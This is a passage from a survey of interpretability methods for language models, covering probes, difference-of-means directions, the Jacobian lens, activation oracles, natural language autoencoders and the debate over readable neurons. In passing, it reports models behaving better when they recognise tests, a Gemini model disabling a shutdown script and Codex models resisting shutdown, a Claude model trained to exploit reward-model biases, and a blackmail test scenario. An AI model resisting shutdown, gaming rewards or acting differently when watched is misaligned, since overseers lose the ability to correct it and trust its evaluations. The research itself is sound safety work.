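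Sparsity also gives the method no way to tell apart mechanisms that are always active together. A commenter under *Linkpost interpreting language model parameters* concedes that VPD would struggle to separate circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. The method also does not remove the problem that motivated it. Turner and colleagues point out that virtual weights calculated between VPD's components will contain similar interference.

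## The view that finding particular features is enough

Sparse dictionaries, transcoders and parameter decomposition all try to break a whole layer or network into parts. Some researchers think they rarely need a full decomposition. To learn whether a model suspects that it is being tested, for example, they need only one direction, and a few well-chosen prompts may be enough to find it, even if the layer's other features are unknown.

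### Google DeepMind's change of course

The best-known supporters of this view are the interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, who had developed Gated and JumpReLU SAEs and released Gemma Scope. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was lowering the priority of its SAE research. They doubted that a model has a definite set of true features to compare a dictionary with, so they proposed testing whether SAEs let researchers do something that simpler methods can't. They argued that SAEs should already pass this test if they will one day help with ambitious goals.

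The researchers tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests, and ordinary linear probes did better. They wouldn't have changed course on that result alone, but other groups had also reported disappointing results from using SAEs for probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). They still considered SAEs useful for exploring a model or a dataset, but thought the field had invested too much in them.

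In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned this into a general policy. The team's main aim is for artificial general intelligence to go well, and it wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It recommends that each project have a "North Star", a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. Each project should also have a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models, such as suppressing that behaviour in one current model. Researchers should first try the methods that take the least effort, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and develop new ones only if those fail. The team welcomes open-ended exploration but suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that would test the findings.

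The team adopted this policy partly because it regretted spending much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Eliminating the error would have been excellent, but nobody could say what reducing it would allow people to do. Google DeepMind lists several obstacles to fully reverse-engineering a network, including the errors that remain even with large dictionaries. When researchers remove one component, others may compensate. Models now also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, which makes their behaviour harder to trace.

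Its main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The direction may also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts this but thinks such experiments should always check for it.

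Another investigation didn't need the model's internals at all. In a test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction came first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. (A group called Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even then.)

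### Probes and differences of means

To train a linear probe, researchers run the model on examples with and without some property and record the activation vector $h$ for each. They then fit a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 when the property is present and close to 0 when it is absent. The model itself doesn't change. A probe gives a score at every token, so researchers also need a rule for judging a whole text. Smith and colleagues generally got the best results by taking the maximum over all positions.

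A sparse probe may use only a few neurons. One simple way to choose them is to rank neurons by how much their average activation differs between the two groups of examples, keep the top $k$, and fit the probe to those alone. With $k = 1$, this tests whether a single neuron is enough to detect the property. A sparse probe is easier to inspect than one that uses the whole layer, but it loses accuracy if the information is spread over many neurons. (Researchers have also used sparse probes to look for superposition.)

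A successful probe shows that a property can be read from the activations. The network may not use that property, so Shi and colleagues place this kind of evidence near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature. To show that the feature helps cause some behaviour, researchers must change the activations and measure what happens.

The difference of means gives a direction that can serve both purposes. Suppose a layer has two dimensions. Two prompts that look like tests give the activations $(5, 3)$ and $(3, 1)$, with mean $(4, 2)$. Two ordinary prompts give $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$, with mean $(1, 1)$. The direction is

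$$d = (4, 2) - (1, 1) = (3, 1)$$

The dot product of $d$ with each activation gives a score for classifying prompts. The test prompts score 18 and 10, and the ordinary ones score 5 and 3. The threshold can be 9, the score of the point halfway between the two means. Steering the model away from treating the first prompt as a test means subtracting $d$ from its activation, which gives $(2, 2)$ and a score of 8, just below the threshold. Ablating the direction removes the whole part of the original activation that lies along it, which leaves $(-0.4, 1.2)$ and a score of zero.

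If activations are sums of features, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, then

$$d = \sum_i \big(\bar f_i^{\,\text{test}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{ordinary}}\big)\, W_i$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$ in each group. Features that are equally strong in both groups cancel out, even if they are in superposition and nobody has identified them. This is why the method needs no dictionary. But every feature that differs between the groups stays in. In the example, suppose that the second coordinate measures formal language, which happened to be a little more common in the test prompts. A very formal ordinary prompt with the activation $(1, 7)$ would then score 10 and count as a test. More prompts help only if they vary in these other respects, and a single pair, like the one used on Sonnet 4.5, cancels only what its two prompts have in common.

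Such a direction can still support a strong prediction. Members of the DeepMind team and others argued in an earlier paper that a single direction controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. If so, ablating the direction should make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, and ablation had this effect.

### The Jacobian lens

Useful directions can also be found without labelled examples. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It gives each token in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer, based on how activations along that direction affect the model's tendency to produce the token, immediately or later in the text.

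Imagine making a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at that position and later ones. The matrix of derivatives that describes this effect is called a Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

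The model has a fixed matrix $W_U$ that turns final activations into a score for each token. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$, apply the model's usual output step, and look at the tokens with the highest scores. An older method, the logit lens, skips $J_\ell$ and so assumes that directions mean the same thing in every layer. It gives similar results in late layers and worse results in earlier layers.

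Averaging matters because a direction can strongly affect a word in one context without representing it in general. Suppose moving along direction A raises the score for "Paris" by 2 in half the contexts and lowers it by 2 in the others, while direction B raises it by 0.5 in every context. On a single prompt, A may look more important, but its average effect is zero, so the lens associates "Paris" with B.

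The top tokens are often words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses such a concept, the researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

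They also tested whether J-lens directions matter more than other directions that carry the same concept. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. For each concept, they took the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, which gave a vector much like a difference of means. The combination of 16 J-lens vectors that best approximated this concept vector accounted for only 6 to 7% of its variance.

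The researchers then replaced the model's chosen concept with another, using either the J-lens component or the remainder, and scaled every change to the same size.

| What they exchanged | Trials with the second concept in the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| J-lens component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Some advantage was to be expected, because the lens selects directions for their effect on output tokens and the task was to name something. Because of the scaling, the table also compares kinds of direction rather than the two parts at their natural sizes. The result of a similar experiment on reasoning is more surprising. It used 90 prompts that, like the one about the spider, require an unstated intermediate step. Exchanging the J-lens component of that step changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared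 with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from altering the J-lens component in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

The lens doesn't capture all the information the model has about a text. In one experiment, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed a question about a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, so it must have used information about the language that the swap didn't change. The basic lens is also limited to concepts that a single token can express.

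In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) partly explain what the method detects. They show that it favours directions along which a small disturbance grows strongly and coherently as it passes through the network. They take no position on whether these directions form a "global workspace", a term from theories of consciousness for information that many parts of the brain can use at once.

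### Systems that describe activations in words

The J-lens produces a list of words, while other systems produce whole sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, building on an earlier method called LatentQA. The question might be "Is this a positive sentiment?", preceded by placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $h$:

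$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The scaling gives every inserted activation the same relative size, whichever layer it came from. The oracle then answers in the usual way. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples with known answers. The examples were questions about instructions the target model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took 10 hours on one H100 chip.

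One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from these versions, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

An oracle can give a correct answer without revealing much about the target model, because it is a language model with knowledge of its own. It might work out the text from the activations and then answer as any reader of that text would. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested LatentQA and a related method with questions such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with LatentQA, answered 64% of the questions correctly from activations, and the untrained model did equally well from the text alone. When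 the model reading the activations had knowledge that the target model lacked, it often answered from that knowledge.

The secret-word test is harder to pass by reconstructing the text, because the word isn't in it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also treats such reconstruction as a serious problem for evaluation. It proposes using better conversational training data, including text the target model wrote, and activations from several layers at once.

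Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispensed with questions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer $V$ writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor $R$ tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

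$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(V(h))\|^2$$

The two parts first train on summaries of ordinary text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The resulting NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This loss does not require descriptions to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them in several other ways. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction, so the two parts had probably not developed a private code. They also edited a description of Claude Opus 4.6's plan for a rhyme, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and changing related words to match. When they steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

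In a third check, the researchers investigated why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

But many details in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA's description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors didn't become rarer with training. Claims were more reliable if they concerned the general theme rather than specifics, or if they recurred at several tokens. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check, and it may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

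Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, attribute the problem to the objective, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much a false claim affects reconstruction. From a description, a reconstructor could pick the right activation out of 40 about 95% of the time, and did equally well after the researchers had made one claim false. The false claim increased the reconstruction's error by 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for a description of a different activation.

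This is mostly because the false claim moved the reconstruction almost at right angles to its existing error. If the existing error has length 0.5 and the reconstruction moves 0.05 at a right angle to it, the new error is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.5025$. The same movement directly away from the target would increase the error to 0.55, a rise twenty times as large. Training on reconstruction therefore does very little to make the verbalizer get such details right.

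Changing how descriptions are trained may reduce false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds unsupported details. Training descriptions to distinguish between whole distributions of possible activations kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in false details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims with other extensions and tested NLAs on auditing tasks, such as noticing that a model has silently made something up. Scores rose early in training but later fell on some of these tasks, so more training is not always better, even when reconstruction keeps improving.

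### Finding only what one looks for

A probe needs labelled examples and an oracle needs a question, so critics object that these targeted methods can find only what somebody has already thought of. Elhage and colleagues, however, wanted to separate features partly to catch dangers that nobody had thought to test for. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues think that studies of SAEs seem to conflict because SAEs may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts but are especially good at finding unknown ones.

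Google DeepMind largely agrees. It calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovery but recommends building a dataset once there is something specific to study. Lindsey and colleagues expect much the same division of labour for attribution graphs. Using SAEs this way doesn't require a complete dictionary. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, which a probe could have exploited. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods could find similar flaws in datasets. Reading a model's written reasoning can also reveal unexpected explanations, as it did with Gemini and the shutdown script.

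The J-lens and NLAs weaken the objection further because neither requires researchers to name a concept first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an oracle whether the model believed an English-speaking user was Russian. They add that a direct question might have led the oracle to guess, so an unprompted mention is better evidence.

They also tested discovery on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim. Other researchers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly give those recipes higher scores. AI agents with access to an NLA could find this motive without seeing the model's training data. An SAE trained on general text had latents for particular biases but none for the idea of a reward model's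 bias, and it didn't reliably help the agents. An unsupervised dictionary can therefore also miss the most important feature.

The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a related objection to judging interpretability by whether a chosen measure improves. Google DeepMind accepts that this can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss real deception. Google DeepMind also accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But it thinks many researchers already prefer such work, so one more person would usually contribute more by working on a concrete task.

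None of these replies provides the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues hoped for, and without one it is hard to conclude anything from failing to find a feature. In the audit of the hidden aim, descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned some of the biases but never reward models. In a test that tempts Opus 4.6 to blackmail an engineer, NLA descriptions at 50 randomly chosen tokens revealed suspicion of a test less often than the model's written reasoning did.

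## The view that neurons can be read directly

A network's neurons already form a complete list of its parts, without the need to train a second model. If researchers could read neurons directly, they would avoid reconstruction errors and would not have to choose a dictionary size. Most of the field gave up on reading neurons directly because so many seemed to be polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, still presents this as the standard view. As an example of a readable neuron, it describes one that would be strongly active on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. Changing that neuron's activation would move the model's output towards or away from blue things.

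A month earlier, Nick Cammarata had argued in the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that most neurons are about as easy to read as this. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, had helped find the mixed neurons in InceptionV1. He calls his thesis a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers can study networks directly, and much of the work on untangling them was unnecessary.

### A second look at the cat, the car and the dog

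Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The 2020 description of it relied partly on images that a computer had optimised to excite it. The Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that Cammarata no longer trusts those images, because the training set contains so many cats and dogs that the optimisation tended to add whiskers and fur that were not needed to excite the neuron.

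Cammarata's team constrained the optimisation to follow the activations that real images produce, and looked for what suppresses the neuron most. V-shaped outlines such as fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat excited it, while round outlines such as balls and wheels suppressed it. On this reading, the neuron detects a shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

A label as broad as "V shape" is easy to fit to a set of images after seeing them. The foxes and fireboats make the label more convincing, since they are neither cats nor cars. Correctly predicting the neuron's response to new shapes before measuring it would be better evidence still.

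The dog neurons matter more, because they were the original evidence for superposition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had thought that the network stored its car feature among unrelated dog neurons so that a later layer could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination of neurons. His team traced the circuit with gradients and ablations. According to 高, they found that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. A car seen from the front also has this property. Its signal passes through these neurons to later circuits, some for cars and some for dogs.

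Cammarata adds that this was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second. Losing the example weakens the historical case for superposition, though superposition may still occur in other networks.

### InceptionV1 with better layers and with less room

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made the neurons look harder to interpret than they were. When he added improvements that designers have since found to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

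He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that even the small ones had readable neurons. These should have been the hardest to read if networks use the same neuron for unrelated things when they run out of neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. For example, a small version had a single neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

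The most extreme test, as 高 describes it, cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. This layer has no bypass, so all information had to pass through the ten neurons. All ten were still interpretable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons for circles replaced a larger family.

This is good evidence that networks can respond to a shortage by merging related features. But the toy model in the first section would not always predict mixing either, because overlapping storage helps in that model only when features are rare. When features are common, the network keeps the most important ones and drops the rest. Curves and circles appear in a large share of photographs, so a harder test of Cammarata's claim would be a squeezed layer deep in a language model, where many features are very rare.

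### Recursive generalization

Cammarata offers another explanation, which he calls recursive generalization, for the neurons that still seem to do several things. During training, a neuron starts to detect new things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

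The idea first appeared in a subsection of a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on, before he could watch neurons grow during training. Now that he can, he says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He also retrained the original InceptionV1, whose later layers still come out messy, and followed the least legible neurons he could find. They were growing into reasonable, neighbouring territory.

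Recursive generalization differs from superposition in why two things share a neuron. Under superposition, they share it because they seldom occur together, so almost any other pair would have done as well. Under recursive generalization, each new response extends an old one, but a long enough chain of extensions can connect nearly anything. 高 gives the example of a neuron that responds first to rapeseed flowers and eventually to broccoli, by way of yellow things, round things and animals in flower fields. Such a chain explains the neuron's responses only if the intermediate steps appeared during training, in that order. Cammarata's observations of training therefore matter more to his case than the chains themselves.

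### The two poles of a gated neuron

The neurons in many current language models differ from the simple kind described at the start. In a design called SwiGLU, each neuron takes two weighted sums of its input $x$. One passes through a smooth function called SiLU and acts as a gate, and the neuron multiplies the two together:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

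The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its fixed output vector. $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and never falls below about $-0.28$. The gate therefore determines whether the neuron has much effect, and the second sum determines the sign.

| Gate sum | SiLU of the gate | Second sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.7 |
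| −3 | −0.14 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −0.14 | −2 | 0.28 |

A gated neuron can thus be strongly active in two opposite ways, which researchers call its poles. It adds $w$ at the positive pole and subtracts $w$ at the negative pole. The two poles can respond to quite different texts, so a study of only the largest positive activations misses what the neuron does at the negative pole.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

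From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and his team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He says results are similar in models with up to trillions of parameters. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models and standards, so much of the increase may not be due to better tools.

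Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the result look better. If 90% of poles have one main function and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then about 81% of neurons have one main function at each pole, and the two functions may be unrelated. A count of poles would score a neuron with two unrelated features at opposite poles as two clean units, even though this arrangement, $h = f_1 - f_2$, is the simplest case of superposition in the toy model.

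Cammarata acknowledges how much the 90% depends on definitions. It changes with what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages belong together, and with how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. He finds that weak activations mostly add related things. A neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for people around him and hats with his slogan, and a neuron for the Titanic does so for other voyages and steam engines. Imperfect tools can also make a neuron appear to have more jobs than it does. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool had missed because it used only earlier text.

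Some evidence contradicts his view of weak activations. In Elhage and colleagues' network with shared neurons, only the weaker activations would have revealed the mixing. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* describes a similar pattern in real language models. Even the neurons most closely tied to one concept responded to others, and each concept tended to produce activations within its own range, with little overlap. An audit that concentrates on one range would therefore find one concept and miss those in other ranges.

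Other researchers have been blunter. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University as saying that the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks the field can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Both could be right even if the 90% figure is correct, because labeling every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together.

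### Removing the weak activations

If weak activations hardly affect what a model does, it matters less that they are mixed. Goodfire tested this in a more formal study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends every token to a few of them. A shared expert also processes every token.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ranked the neurons in the chosen experts by activation strength, separately for each layer and token. They kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the original loss had been 2, the typical probability of the correct next token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and the bottom 3% of its activations.

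In an independent study, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. When the shared expert is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient, since 12% are then enough to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

The study also applied the 2.9% limit to 22 other open models. In every family of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed per token rose.

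| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These counts show that "sparse" is a relative term here. Each neuron may still be easy to read, but nobody can read 286,000 labels to explain one token, so researchers would need a way to select the neurons that matter for a given question.

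inneratom-ai raises a second doubt, about neurons in experts. They look unusually selective, but a router has already sorted the tokens they receive. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. Some of the cleanness may therefore come from the sorting. The study did not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

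### Grouping a neuron's firings by what they do

Whether a neuron counts as having one job depends partly on whether the inputs that activate it must resemble each other. Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations by their role in the computation rather than by the resemblance of the inputs. For each passage, they trace a small circuit connecting the neuron to the earlier neurons that drove its activation and the later parts of the model that used it. They then cluster the circuits, and each cluster is a mode of the neuron.

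Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that mattered far more than the others to the model's output. The rest had only a few important modes. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

This is a sensible way to look at neurons, but it groups texts by the circuits involved rather than by whether they seem related to a reader. Two texts that seem unrelated can belong to one mode if similar neurons drive the activation and similar neurons use it. The number of modes also depends on how finely the clustering divides the circuits, much as the number of "jobs" in the Qwen3-32B audit depended on what counted as one job.

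### Describing neurons in words

OpenAI's 2023 project had language models describe neurons and test each description by using it to predict activations, a method researchers now also use for SAE latents. A single explanation often fitted a neuron's activations badly. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to split a neuron's behaviour into components and revise the description after comparing it with the activations. In three open models, its descriptions matched the activations better than those written in one pass.

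Tigges and colleagues let agents run experiments on a neuron before describing it, and tested the descriptions in several ways. A judge model given a description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text.

Random text is an easy comparison. The description "US states" would do well for the Colorado neuron, because few random passages mention any state. The accuracy is also less useful in practice for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires on one in a thousand passages of ordinary text, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. Only about one in fifty of the passages the judge picked out would then make the neuron fire.

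The simulation test is more demanding. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which raised the model's loss, and then put back activations that a model had predicted, token by token, from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the increase in loss that could be reversed. The test also measures the effect on the model, which is valuable because Bricken and colleagues had shown that activations can be easy to predict even in a network with shuffled weights.

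In the last test, a model used the description to write text meant to activate the neuron. Some of this text activated it more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that the descriptions capture what activates a neuron most, though it doesn't show what causes its moderate activations.

All these results depend on the texts that the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation should help most in unfamiliar situations, and suggests trying the methods on harder material than ordinary documents. Examples include patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, random words, strings known to cause odd behaviour, system prompts and attempts to break a model's safeguards. A fair minimum standard would be that a description predicts the model's behaviour better than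 reading the prompt does.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations of the same neurons changed with the dataset. Safety researchers care especially about unusual inputs, so explanations that hold only on common text would be of limited use.

### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

A neuron may fire on unrelated texts and still have the same effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that is active on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to produce "John". An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name. The neuron has this effect when its activation is negative, so one has to reverse its output vector to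 see what it adds.

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, examined three common objections to studying neurons. The first is that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, which lists the tokens that a direction makes more likely, and tested their readings by switching neurons off. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

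That rate is low, but the claim concerns only what a neuron contributes on one occasion. The same neuron could contribute something unrelated at its other pole. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Turner, Wu and Batson, takes the opposing view and describes each neuron as contributing to several features, depending on context. The J-lens also misses concepts that no single token expresses, so the rate would not include unrelated concepts of that kind.

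The second objection is that a model may represent the same concept differently in different layers, which would make it hard to relate neurons across layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by adding a neuron's output at another layer instead of its own. The output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes neurons easier to compare because researchers don't need a separate translation for each layer.

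The residual stream can hold features in superposition even if the neurons are readable. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, which all write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so most of their output vectors must overlap with others even if each neuron has a clear meaning. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She thinks the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that compression in both would cause too much interference. She also cites as evidence the parameter decomposition of Goodfire's small language model, which found fewer live MLP subcomponents than the model has neurons. If she is right, researchers could read the neurons but would still find interference in the weights between them.

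### Facts that need many neurons

Shone and Dunlap's third objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They found that this is largely true, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, so they concluded that facts are distributed but still readable.

Neurons can each have a sensible label even when removing any one of them doesn't change the model's answer. Suppose the correct answer scores 3 points higher than its nearest rival before the model turns scores into probabilities, and 60 neurons each add 0.1 to that lead. Removing one neuron leaves a lead of 2.9, so the answer stays the same. The lead disappears only after 30 are removed. An auditor who tests one neuron at a time would therefore conclude that none of them matters.

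This weakens the case for the single neuron as the unit of explanation. For some purposes, a group of neurons may be a better one. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) describes a way to find such groups without training an autoencoder. It puts the activations in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximates it as

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

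Each column of $Z$ is a combination of a few neurons that tend to be active together, and $Y$ records how strongly each combination is active on each token. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, steering with these combinations worked better than with SAE latents or a difference of means. Related concepts shared some neurons, which suggests that the groups have an internal structure that a list of separate directions would hide. This approach still uses the network's own neurons, but interprets them in groups instead of one by one.

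### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues found that a circuit for subject-verb agreement needed fewer than 100 SAE latents, compared with about 1,500 neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this gap to two choices in the earlier method. It repeats the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of sentence, using 300 pairs of examples to find each circuit and 40 others to test it.

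Earlier work had treated each coordinate of an MLP layer's output as a neuron, although those axes have no special meaning. Arora and colleagues' first change was to use the activations of the hidden units instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Some gap between neurons and SAE latents remained.

Second, Arora and colleagues changed how the effect of each neuron is estimated. Marks and colleagues had averaged gradients over several points, which is noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same output on the given input. It holds fixed the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the part of SiLU that multiplies $z$. The estimated effect of a neuron is then the difference between its activations on two contrasting sentences, multiplied by the gradient of the output in this simplified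 model.

A gated neuron needs one more rule. Suppose its two factors are 3 and 2, so the activation is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives $3 \times 2 = 6$ and $2 \times 3 = 6$, which add up to 12, twice the activation. RelP halves both, so each factor receives 3 and the total is 6. RelP also needs only one backward pass, compared with ten for the older method.

With both changes, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect results on two tests. When the researchers fixed all other neurons at their average values, the model still chose the right verb form. Fixing only those 200 lowered performance nearly as much as fixing every neuron. Circuits built from neurons were then as sparse as those built from SAE latents, and they needed no error nodes.

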